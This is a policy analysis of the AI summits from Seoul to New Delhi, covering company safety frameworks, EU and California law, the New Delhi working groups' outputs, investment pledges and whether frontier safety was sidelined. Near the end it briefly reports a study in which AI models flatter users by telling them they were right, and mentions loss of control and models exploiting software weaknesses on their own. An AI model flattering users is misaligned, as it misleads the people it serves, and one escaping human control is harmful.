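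Other changes made the promises more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development in some circumstances, and said it would publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

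The argument for such changes is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. If its competitors carry on, one of them will build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company will lose its influence over what happens next. This may well be true, but it was equally true in May 2024, when the companies promised to stop and made no exception for what others did. Their promise was most useful when a competitor was pressing ahead. Permission to revise an approach does not obviously include permission to give up the result it was meant to achieve.

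The rewriting also shows why collective promises have an advantage over individual ones. A company can stop more easily if it trusts that the others will stop too. The Seoul commitments came close to providing that trust because many competitors made the same promise on the same day, but without common thresholds or outside checks, no company could be sure the others would stop.

### From promises to law

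Bengio and Hendrycks were right that legislation would follow the Seoul commitments, at least in Europe and California. Lawmakers there adopted much of the commitments' content and added penalties.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must write a framework, define which risks they will accept, and give the framework to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These commitments are very close to what companies promised in Seoul, but now a regulator can ask to see the evidence. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers from August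 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Mistral, which had no framework on METR's list, thus accepted a duty under European law that it had apparently not fulfilled voluntarily. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses the code is still subject to the Act and must show compliance another way.

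California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

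| Promise in Seoul | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Yes, for large developers |
| Publish it | Only a summary, if necessary | Yes, with sensitive details removed |
| Set risk thresholds | Yes, chosen by the company and open to challenge by the AI Office | Yes, chosen by the company |
| Stop if the risk is too high | Yes, under the code | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
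| Penalty | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable without specifying what they should be. This could perversely expose a company with a strict framework to more legal risk than a company with a vague one. A company can also loosen its legal duties in California by loosening its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The European code leaves less room for this, because the AI Office can dispute a company's judgement about which risks are acceptable.

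By the time of the New Delhi summit, the largest developers had legal duties on frontier risk in two of their most important markets, regardless of what the summit asked of them. Those duties soften the effect of the change in subject between Seoul and New Delhi, but they do less for countries outside Europe and the United States. The Seoul commitments were meant to apply wherever a company worked, and most of the governments at New Delhi have no comparable law of their own.

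### The New Delhi promises so far

It is too early to say that any company has broken the usage-data pledge, because the findings are not due until the Geneva summit in 2027. Some signatories were already publishing this kind of research. Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people give its Claude models, in February 2025, a year before the pledge. OpenAI and academic economists released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. Anthropic published another edition of its index in March 2026, but would probably have done so without the summit.

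The pledge will help most if it brings in companies that have published little or produces figures that governments can compare. Each company currently sorts tasks into its own categories and decides which countries to report on. Without common definitions, a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka could receive several incompatible accounts of its labour market.

On languages, The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian partners: Karya, which collects language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which builds tools for courts. These partners suggest that the tests will mostly measure how useful Claude is in farming and law, although wrong advice in either field can do harm. During the summit, Cohere's research arm released models that work in more than 70 languages, but this is separate from testing how well models perform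 in those languages. Ravindran mentions that MLCommons, an industry body funded by AI companies, is working on test suites for under-represented languages, which the signatories could adopt as a common standard.

METR's public list of safety frameworks showed that six of the original Seoul companies had not delivered theirs. Nobody appears to be keeping a similar list of what each New Delhi signatory has done. Unless someone starts one before Geneva, it will be hard to tell which companies are keeping their New Delhi pledges.

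## What the New Delhi working groups produced

India's seven working groups met between October 2025 and January 2026 and produced principles, playbooks, online libraries and plans for networks. Most of this was still text by mid-2026, although IndiaAI, the government programme that organised the summit, had written beforehand of an urgent need to move "beyond aspirational frameworks toward concrete, measurable impact".

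More than 100 countries took part in the groups in some way, but far fewer endorsed the results, all of which are voluntary. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), an article in the pro-government weekly Organiser, gives between 22 and 24 endorsers for each of four documents. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Kochi think tank CPPR, gives similar figures for two other initiatives. The table's list of partner countries comes from the reference page *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

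| Working group and India's partner chairs | Deliverable | Endorsers | Funding | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital (Philippines, Rwanda) | Guiding principles on skilling and reskilling | 24 countries and organisations | No public figure | Published |
| | Playbook on AI and jobs, with the International Labour Organization | Unknown | No public figure | Issued |
| Inclusion for social empowerment (Nigeria, Switzerland) | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF | No public figure | Text published, activity unclear |
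| Safe and trusted AI (Brazil, Japan) | Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries and UNICEF | Too little for development work | Not launched by June, later status unclear |
| | Guidance note on AI governance | 22 countries | No public figure | Published |
| Science (none listed) | Network of AI for Science Institutions | Unknown | No public figure | Still taking shape in June |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency (France) | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI | 22 countries | No public figure | Published |
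| | Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | Unknown | No public figure | Issued |
| Democratizing AI resources (Egypt, Kenya) | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and organisations | No public figure | Published |
| AI for economic development and social good (Indonesia, Netherlands) | Global AI Impact Commons | Unknown | Philanthropic partners, no public figure | Several case studies by June |

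Singh counts 25 signatories to the Charter, including both countries and international organisations. Kulkarni and CPPR give 22 countries, so organisations or late signatures could account for the other three.

Each of these documents has about a quarter as many endorsers as the summit declaration. The United States did not endorse the Trusted AI Commons, according to CPPR, although it endorsed the declaration, which recognizes the Commons' "development". Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore endorsed both. Nigeria endorsed the Commons but not the declaration, so it probably had no general objection to the summit's work.

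### A library of tests, without money to write them

The Trusted AI Commons, originally the AI Safety Commons, is meant to be a shared online collection for countries that have few AI specialists. It would hold benchmarks, tools for auditing AI systems, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

CPPR gives the example of a country like Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to know whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. Its officials could take a benchmark from the Commons, adapt it to local languages, and compare the system's errors across groups of citizens before signing the contract. Otherwise they would have to pay for their own test or trust the seller.

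India is to host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group will meet twice a year. Volunteers will contribute the material. Countries can take what they want and fit it into their own rules, and nobody will check whether they do.

Ravindran, the working group's chair, told Singh in their June podcast that the Commons "did not receive sufficient budgetary commitments" to do development work, so it will start by collecting what others have already made. His team had begun gathering material, and he expected a launch "soon".

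This is a serious limitation, because Ravindran himself says that the Global South lacks suitable tools, datasets and benchmarks. The Commons can make existing tests easier to find, but it can't supply missing ones. He hopes that people will find it useful and that it will expose the gaps and lead to research funding. That could happen, but only if the Commons, which doesn't have much money, attracts enough users to persuade funders.

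The Commons does have support from elsewhere. Ravindran said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all welcomed the idea, though the budget problem was still unsolved in June. The OECD, which already runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, agreed to feature the Commons' resources there. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs Summary Statement 2026* (2026) also lists contributing to the Commons among the plans of the Global Partnership on AI. This help should bring the Commons more users, but it also means the Commons has to offer something the OECD's catalogue doesn't, most obviously its focus on places with little data, money or computing power.

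### A guidance note that prescribes nothing

The working group's other product, the guidance note on AI governance, lists the issues that a national AI policy should address. Ravindran insists that it is neither a framework nor a policy that a country could simply adopt.

The note covers both regulation and what Ravindran calls enablement. For instance, a government writing its first AI policy would find reminders to consider training and computing power as well as what to forbid. The group took principles for its first draft from India's governance guidelines, which Ravindran also helped write. He suggests treating those guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the note into a policy.

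Ravindran said that he and his Brazilian and Japanese co-chairs discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about the substance. He also said that almost none of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive.

He is probably right about that, and a checklist can help a ministry with only two or three people working on AI. But a government could consider every issue on the list, act on none of them, and still have followed the note. The group could have set a few minimum expectations, such as some way for people to report serious failures, and let each country decide how to meet them. Ravindran's account suggests that even this would have lost the group endorsements.

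### Collecting success stories

The Global AI Impact Commons collects examples of AI that already works in practice, mainly for governments deciding what to buy. Shruti Mittal and Singh, in the Carnegie India collection, say that promising projects often get stuck in "pilot purgatory", where a trial succeeds but nobody expands it. Countries with similar problems also rarely learn from one another's projects.

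Each entry therefore follows a standard format. It describes what the system does, who the partners were and what results they measured, then lists the technology, money and staff another country would need to copy it. In principle, a health ministry could compare two diagnostic tools from different countries and see which it could afford.

India already had a very similar collection, NITI Aayog's *Frontier Tech Repository*. It contains over 200 stories about technology in India, each with the problem, the partners, the measured outcome and a path to replication. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog chaired the working group that produced the international version. The summit also produced six casebooks describing more than 170 innovations, according to Kulkarni. With so many examples available, reliable evidence about them would be more valuable than more examples.

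### Adalat AI

Mittal and Singh use Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit that makes transcription software for courts, to show how the Commons works. India has about 50 million pending cases, and Adalat AI's co-founder, Arghya Bhattacharya, says that 90% of the country's courts have no stenographer. Judges write down testimony by hand while everyone waits. The software transcribes testimony in several Indian languages as the witness talks, and its developers trained it on legal vocabulary.

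According to a profile in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Adalat AI offers the software free to Indian courts and costs roughly $240,000 to $360,000 a year to run. By October 2025 the software was in more than 4,000 courtrooms across nine states, according to Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025), a record of a talk by Bhattacharya. Kerala made it compulsory for recording witness testimony from November 2025. Bhattacharya also said that the judiciary in some states had started to fund the organisation.

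The evidence of its benefits is much weaker than the evidence of its spread. Bhattacharya said that judges using tools like Adalat AI get through two to three times as much work, for example six to eight witness depositions a day instead of three. According to Stanford's summary of the talk, randomised controlled trials have demonstrated this. But in the transcript, Bhattacharya says that a full trial is still under way and that this is how his team is "coming up with these numbers", so the figures are preliminary at best. He also projected that cases would finish 30% to 50% sooner if every judge in the country used the software.

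Faster depositions do not speed up a whole case by the same amount. Suppose recording testimony takes half of a judge's day. Even if the software made recording instantaneous, the judge could do only twice as much work, because hearings, reading and writing judgments would take as long as before. Cases also stall because lawyers ask for adjournments or witnesses fail to appear, and transcription does little to prevent either.

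Independent researchers are now testing the software. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, a project description from a research centre specialising in randomised trials, mentions a pilot in Odisha that randomly assigned 80 courtrooms to use the software or carry on as before. The next step is a statewide trial. The researchers will count closed cases, adjournments and judgments, and also assess the quality of the judgments, which matters because a court could work faster by being careless. J-PAL gives no results yet.

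A completed trial in Pakistan found a much smaller effect from a different kind of tool. Researchers built an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and ran a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Productivity rose by 6.3%, a figure the economist David Autor called credible in Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Adalat AI could do better because, unlike JudgeGPT, it is a transcription tool. But such a small gain in a careful trial is a good reason to wait for J-PAL's results before accepting a gain of 100% or 200%.

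It is unclear how far the software has spread in Africa. Mittal and Singh write that African courts are piloting it. An undated profile in Stanford Social Innovation Review says that Adalat AI had expanded to Ghana and started pilots in Nigeria and Kenya, but Bhattacharya said in October 2025 that the company was "in talks" with Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia. Kenyan courts do need such a tool. CIO Africa's *Judiciary Set to Launch AI Adoption Policy Framework* reports that they have no stenographers and are piloting a transcription system, though it does not name the supplier.

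According to the entry in the Commons, African countries could easily copy the project because they share India's common law history and the software needs few resources. Shared legal traditions help with vocabulary and procedure, but not with handling speech, which is the software's main job. Adalat AI hired lawyers to prepare training data for Indian courts, and a version for Ghana would presumably need recordings of Ghanaian accents and languages.

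Mittal and Singh call Adalat AI a "proven and scalable model". Courts have adopted it, which is more than most pilots achieve, but there is not yet proof that it gets people justice sooner. DRK Foundation, one of its funders, also describes its growth in terms of adoption, mentioning in *Adalat AI* an expansion to more than 20,000 courts and, by the 2027 financial year, five more countries. If the Impact Commons accepts adoption and a developer's own figures as proof of impact, governments may copy popular projects instead of effective ones.

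### Who will look after the libraries

Mittal and Singh warn that the Impact Commons could become an unreliable archive unless it gets a permanent institution, stable funding and staff to check new entries and update old ones. Carnegie India helped create it, so they have no reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They also suggest adding "failure stories" about projects that did harm or quietly shut down. This would make the collection far more useful, because a ministry that reads only about successes can't tell how often similar projects fail.

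The complaint that nobody owns these libraries applies more to the Impact Commons than to the Trusted AI Commons, which at least has a planned secretariat. IndiaAI leaves the Impact Commons off its list of the summit's key outcomes, though this may be because the list consists of documents.

CPPR argues that a collection of testing tools will not earn public trust if nobody has to audit the systems that governments use. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* adds that the declaration recommends open-source AI and other shared digital resources but makes no concrete commitments to them.

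Ravindran replies that these are "early days". Kulkarni argues that shared voluntary frameworks are "necessary precursors to binding agreements". Some treaties began that way, but many voluntary frameworks never lead to anything binding. Ravindran says governments endorsed the guidance note because it placed no obligations on them.

One agreement from the summit does have a numerical target and a deadline. India, Italy and Kenya announced a partnership to spread AI in African farming, health care, education and public services, using voice tools that work in local languages and with poor internet connections, according to The Economic Times' *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* (2026). BABL AI's *India, Italy and Kenya Launch Trilateral Partnership to Expand Sovereign AI* describes a wider goal of 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030, though the partners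 will have to define a pathway before anyone can measure progress.

### The $250 billion

The investment pledges were separate from what the working groups produced, and much larger. Singh puts the total at over $200 billion, while CPPR and EnterpriseAM put it at $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively, which together make up 84% of the higher total.

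| Pledge | Amount | Period | New at the summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion | Seven or ten years | Announced there, but the share that was already planned is unclear |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035 | Announced there, but the share that was already planned is unclear |
| Google's AI hub in Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | Not given | No, Google announced it in October 2025 |

Sources disagree about the period over which Reliance plans to invest. Adarsh Ranjan, in the collection that Singh introduced, gives seven years, or about $16 billion a year, while Kulkarni gives a decade, or about $11 billion a year. These are plans rather than contracts, and Kulkarni adds "if realised".

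The summit probably deserves only part of the credit for the investment. Ranjan points out that India's 2026–27 budget introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use data centres in the country, and that building them in India is unusually cheap, at about $7 per watt of capacity. Companies had good reasons to invest even without the summit, which gave them an audience for the announcement.

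The government's own pledge is easier to check. Singh reports a target of 100,000 subsidised AI chips by the end of 2026. Even with the 20,000 chips the government promised during the summit, India would be about 42,000 short of that target.

Very little of this money would help the working groups' projects, because private investors expect a return and a free library of safety tests will not provide one. Companies promised hundreds of billions for data centres, while the Trusted AI Commons could not find enough money to develop its own tests.

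### Water and power

India's data centres could draw about 1.5 gigawatts of power in 2025, four times as much as in 2020. Ranjan cites forecasts of 9 gigawatts by 2030, which would raise their share of national electricity use from under 1% to about 3%. This demand is concentrated in a few places. A very large data centre can need close to a gigawatt and its own high-voltage substation. Other customers may pay for the new lines through higher bills. India's grid already loses more than 16% of the electricity it carries, about twice the world average, and data centres switch to diesel generators when the grid fails.

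Water is the more worrying problem. Most of India's data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which are all short of it. Ranjan cites estimates that data centres used 150 billion litres in 2025 and will use 358 billion by 2030. His other figure, 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt, would give only about 38 billion litres in 2025 and 230 billion in 2030. The larger estimates may include water that power stations use to generate the electricity, but Ranjan does not explain the difference. Either way, consumption would more than double in five years, and data centres in dry cities would compete with households and farmers for groundwater.

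Indian law does little to prevent this. Ranjan writes that a developer can build a data centre without a full environmental impact assessment, and that the government's efficiency guidelines carry no penalties. States compete for investors by offering cheap land and electricity, and few of their policies mention sustainability.

The Indian government's Economic Survey for 2026 warned that data centres could put "severe stress" on the grid and on groundwater. At the summit, India endorsed the guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI, which support measuring how much energy and water AI systems use. Adani promised to run its new data centres on renewable power.

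These replies deal with only part of the problem. Renewable power cuts emissions, but data centres still need cooling and substations. Common measurements would help regulators only if companies have to publish them. Ranjan wants the government to set conditions now, while companies are still choosing sites, because changing a finished data centre costs much more. Since the principles are voluntary, India can endorse them and still approve every project without such conditions.

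### Who is measuring the results

The working groups' products have different aims, so each needs its own measure of success. The Trusted AI Commons will have succeeded if a government uses one of its tests to find a fault in an AI system, and then fixes or rejects the system. The guidance note will have worked if it helps policymakers deal with an issue they had overlooked in a national policy. The test for the Impact Commons is whether a country copies one of its projects and an independent study finds that people there benefited. The Charter should lead to cheaper computing power or better data for researchers who lack them. Data-centre pledges count once companies have spent the money, and a fair assessment would count the water and electricity the centres use against them.

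Counting endorsements, case studies or visitors to a website would be much easier, and would show almost nothing about any of this.

The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, recommends linking the summit's results to the UN's scientific panel on AI and its dialogue on AI governance. The UN could give the projects a more permanent base, since each summit has a new host with its own priorities. The link would be awkward for the United States, which dislikes the UN dialogue, but the US has not endorsed the Trusted AI Commons anyway.

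A week after the summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to track what governments and companies had agreed at all four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". It planned to use UN meetings in 2026 to discuss progress before Geneva. No such tracker appears to be public yet. J-PAL's study of Adalat AI is the clearest case of independent researchers measuring a result that the summit promoted, but it covers only one entry in one of the two libraries.

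## Participants' accounts: was safety sidelined?

Participants in the New Delhi summit disagree about how much of it dealt with safety. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, says most of the events were related to safety. DGA Group wrote in the month of the summit that safety "was not a core summit theme".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. Ravindran includes job losses and the harm AI could do to people's relationships, whereas DGA Group was looking for the dangers that had worried the Bletchley delegates: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Those dangers came up in New Delhi mostly in side events and smaller sessions, and seldom in leaders' public speeches.

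### The 60 percent figure

In their June 2026 podcast, Singh and Ravindran both rejected the idea that India neglected safety. Ravindran estimated that "more than 60 percent" of the summit's events and discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". He cited the many debates on open-source AI as an example, and argued that all of this helps people develop and use AI safely.

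The figure therefore doesn't measure attention to frontier risk, or even to safety in a fairly broad sense. A session on cheaper computing power for African universities would count towards it. The episode's written notes make the figure sound stronger than it was, because they list the subjects as "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration" and leave out access.

The official programme can't settle whether safety was sidelined, because IndiaAI's *Agenda* (2026) describes each day briefly and lists no session titles. The nearest thing to a count of sessions by topic is NanoBits' newsletter *IndiaAI Impact Summit* (2026). Its editor collected the titles of all 529 sessions that the organisers streamed on YouTube and used an AI tool to sort them into 14 categories.

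Governance and policy had 92 sessions, 17% of the total, and society and social good, the largest category, had 124. Together they make up 41%, so Ravindran would need to count about a hundred more sessions to reach 60%. He could do that under his definition, but most of those sessions would have little to do with preventing harm.

Most of the 17% was not about frontier risk. The three most-watched governance sessions covered quality standards, Indian computing infrastructure and the use of AI in public audits. NanoBits also found that biosecurity got little attention, although its editor considered it perhaps the most lopsided risk in AI. The survey is better evidence than an estimate from memory, but it is rough. One person compiled it, relying on AI tools and without watching every session, and it leaves out anything the organisers did not stream.

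Counting titles that mention frontier risk would not be much better, because titles can mislead in both directions. Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) transcribes a session whose title suggests a talk on European regulation, but the speakers discussed loss of control, military AI and whether companies should slow down. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) covers a session held an hour earlier that had "safety" in its title, but its main argument was that people should look beyond technical safety to the institutions that use AI.

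### What leaders said about risk

DGA Group reports that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were "largely absent" from the public discussions among political and industry leaders. Judging by the leaders' speeches, which are easier to check than the hundreds of panels, this seems right about the politicians. However, the heads of two leading AI companies raised such risks on 19 February, the day of the leaders' plenary.

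In his keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. He warned that openly available biological models could help people create new pathogens, and that nobody yet knew how to think about a superintelligence aligned with a dictator. He said the world needed regulation "urgently" and might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, to coordinate governments and respond quickly. The following day, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

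Altman also defended his company's practice of releasing increasingly capable models in steps so that society has time to adapt. This makes sense for harms that build up gradually, such as cheating in schools, but it is less reassuring about pathogens, since one failure could cause a disaster.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke for about five minutes. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he expected AI models to surpass most humans at most things within a few years. In one sentence, he listed his worries about the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, but saw an even stronger opportunity in studying AI's economic effects together. Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) reported that,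 in a separate talk that day, he said AI systems must behave predictably and stay under human control.

UN Secretary-General Guterres spoke about the dangers in more general terms. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he called for guardrails that preserve human oversight, for "common safety measures" and for governments to prevent misuse, but he did not mention weapons or loss of control. He was most pointed about power and children, saying that a few countries and "the whims of a few billionaires" must not decide the future of AI, and that no child should be "a test subject for unregulated AI".

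| Speaker | Frontier risks mentioned | Other dangers mentioned | What the speaker had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | New pathogens, superintelligence serving dictators | Job losses, concentrated power, new kinds of war | More than 100 million people in India use ChatGPT every week |
| Amodei | Autonomous behaviour, misuse by individuals and governments | Job losses | Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru and announced a partnership with Infosys |
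| Guterres | None specifically, only "misuse" | Inequality, bias, energy and water use, harm to children | He wanted $3 billion for a UN fund and support for UN talks on AI |
| Modi | None specifically, though he wanted humans to keep control | Deepfakes, harm to children | He was the host and wanted investment |

Altman and Amodei's mentions of frontier risk are significant because both men had commercial reasons to please their hosts. But such warnings can help a company by making its products sound powerful, and neither man announced a new restriction on his company's models in his speech.

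Macron focused on dependence on American or Chinese models. DGA Group adds that after his talks with Modi on child safety, India seemed ready to set age limits for social media.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio spoke at the research symposium. New India Abroad's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the topic of Bengio's keynote as frontier research. The symposium was on the 18th, the day before the leaders' plenary, so its main audience was researchers. On YouTube, their session drew about 19,000 views, more than any governance panel but less than half as many as the most popular session, which was on job skills.

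Bengio also spoke at the session on the European code of practice, and closed by saying that the EU's AI Office needs the means to enforce the code. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, told the audience that he agreed.

### The hotel and the convention centre

The fullest discussion of frontier risk took place away from the convention centre. AI Safety Connect, a group that brings officials and researchers together on the subject, held an invitation-only day at the Imperial Hotel on 18 February. It scheduled panels for the morning and parallel sessions on technical research and policy for the afternoon. One workshop, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks" (AI Safety Connect, 2026), built on an earlier public call for governments to agree on things AI must never do.

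The organisers felt that the main event was neglecting their subject. At one of their closed briefings, a speaker said that people talk about AI constantly but that safety "doesn't receive equal attention", according to CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In the announcement for another event, *Shared Responsibility*, AI Safety Connect blamed a political climate in which countries race to build their own AI "often at the expense of AI safety". Groups that promote AI safety will rarely think it gets enough attention, but DGA Group, which advises companies, described the same divide between the side events and the leaders' sessions.

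But speakers also discussed frontier risk outside the hotel. In the session on the European code, Benifei called for more cooperation on loss of control and military AI. He thought this cooperation had to come from governments because it was not the companies' role, and he told leaders, "Don't lose any more time." According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Stuart Russell argued at a session on international safety coordination that AI safety requires governments to act together because harms cross borders.

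Researchers also used the summit to launch a network on AI safety in the Global South. Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Global Partnership Network 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the launch of the "Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation", with Ravindran's research centre among the organisers. By June, Ravindran was calling it the "Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI", an example of how the vocabulary was changing.

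Nobody could see more than a small part of the summit. A delegate who sat through eight sessions a day for five days would have attended 40, fewer than a tenth of those on YouTube. The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* (2026) mentions speakers who missed their own events because of traffic. It also quotes Amodei, who later called the summit "extremely disorganised" and said this was true of all such meetings.

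Participants' accounts are good evidence that certain conversations took place, but poor evidence of how common they were, partly because they depend on where each person spent the week. Someone who went to the Imperial Hotel would remember a lot of talk about frontier risk, while someone who stayed in the exhibition hall might remember none.

Ravindran knew more than most about the working groups, but he was also judging his own work. His interviewer, Nidhi Singh, opened by saying that the criticism of the summit was "not right", so he faced little challenge. Yet in another episode of the same podcast, Singh asked a guest who had attended all four summits how the conversation had shifted from existential risk and frontier safety to economic opportunity.

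Ravindran does not really deny that it shifted. He told Singh that an exclusive focus on safety might have been "counterproductive" once the summit came to the Global South, and that he was glad the organisers had talked about impact more broadly. This defence of the change deserves to be judged separately from the 60% figure.

### The case for putting development first

Ravindran thinks existential risk is a fine topic for countries that don't need AI to provide basic services. Where people lack good health care and schools, he said, it is wrong to start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk".

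Ravindran's argument depends heavily on his figure of 0.0001%. At that risk, one in a million, the expected loss in a world of eight billion people is 8,000 lives. Better clinics could easily save more than that, and he would be right to start with them. If the risk were 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and no plausible improvement in Indian clinics would justify ignoring it. Ravindran gave no source for his figure and may have meant only that the risk is tiny. But people who agree with him about the needs of poor countries could still reject his conclusion because they think the risk is larger.

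Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI programme and was a lead organiser of the summit, gave a different reason before it began. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), he said that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", but that conversations had moved on from Bletchley and "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

This is true but shows little, because even a 5% chance of disaster each year would leave about a 90% chance of getting through two years unharmed. The Bletchley delegates had also feared existential risk from later models, not from those of 2023. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had said, earlier in the month of the New Delhi summit, that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

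Supporters of India's approach have a stronger case when they say that earlier discussions gave developing countries too little voice. India was not among the ten governments that backed the testing statement at Bletchley. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, told Transformer that her own field, AI safety, had not done a good job of including the Global South, "which is a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, likewise said that mainstream safety discussions had not adequately included the expertise and realities of the Global South.

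Hearing from more people would probably have changed the list of dangers as well as their order. Ravindran considers emotional dependence on AI the most neglected risk. He mentioned a study suggesting that people who have been rude to someone online are less likely to apologise after discussing it with an AI model, because the model tells them they were right. He doesn't think researchers should wait to study such effects until they have dealt with existential risk, and there are surely enough researchers to do both.

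Some participants also argued that AI has to be safe if it is to spread. Ravindran said AI should be safe and people should see it as safe. In the session on the European code, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce said organisations are slow to use AI because they don't know when to trust it, which is a very different question in medicine than in customer service.

Demand for trustworthy products gives companies a good reason to prevent harms to their users. A hospital will stop buying a diagnostic tool that misses tumours, so the maker has a reason to fix it. But if the model behind the tool could also help a stranger in another country make a pathogen, the tool would still diagnose patients accurately and its maker would lose no customers. Customer demand therefore gives companies little reason to address risks like this one, which fall on people who neither buy nor use the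 product.

### What African governments say they want

India said it spoke for the Global South, and a study of African policy partly tests that claim. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and official statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of the African Union and 13 countries. They rated each strategy for its emphasis on development and its attention to safety.

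Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the general mood when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Every strategy scored "high" on development, but the scores for safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

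India was right that these governments put development first, but doing so did not require them to play down safety, since more than half of the strategies also give it at least moderate attention.

Little of the safety they have in mind concerns frontier risk, though. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" dangers, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and advanced systems with harmful goals. They found a good deal about proximate dangers and very little about structural ones. They suggest that proximate harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, and that politicians notice them because deepfakes often target politicians.

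Iluobe and Selvan also reject the idea that safety is a luxury poor countries can afford only later, partly because some of the harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They add that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent, so the low priority of safety may not be entirely the governments' own choice.

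The study's ratings depend on the authors' judgement and cover only what governments say, which can vary between documents. Ethiopia, for example, scored "medium to high" for its strategy but "low" for its speeches. The authors also want African governments to pay more attention to safety, and they thank people at an effective altruism conference, where concern about frontier risk is common, for inspiring some of their ideas. They therefore have a reason to stress what is missing, but not to exaggerate the attention these governments pay to safety.

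### Why frontier risk may matter more to poorer countries

The shortage of doctors that makes AI attractive to India also makes a new disease more dangerous there. Poorer countries generally have fewer hospital beds and laboratories, and less money for vaccines. An engineered virus could start anywhere and do most of its damage in countries that had no say in how developers tested the AI model that helped create it. Cyberattacks could also do more damage in poor countries, where a ministry often runs the same software as one in a rich country but has fewer people to repair it.

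By June 2026 this was no longer hypothetical, and Ravindran was among those worried. In the months after the summit, new models had proved able to find and exploit software weaknesses on their own. He told Singh that people had not really expected this. He thought the capability could be useful if countries quickly found and fixed their own weaknesses first. But he said India had to "rely on someone else's frontier model" for this, and that it was not yet clear whether Indian models could do the job, because their developers had concentrated on other uses.

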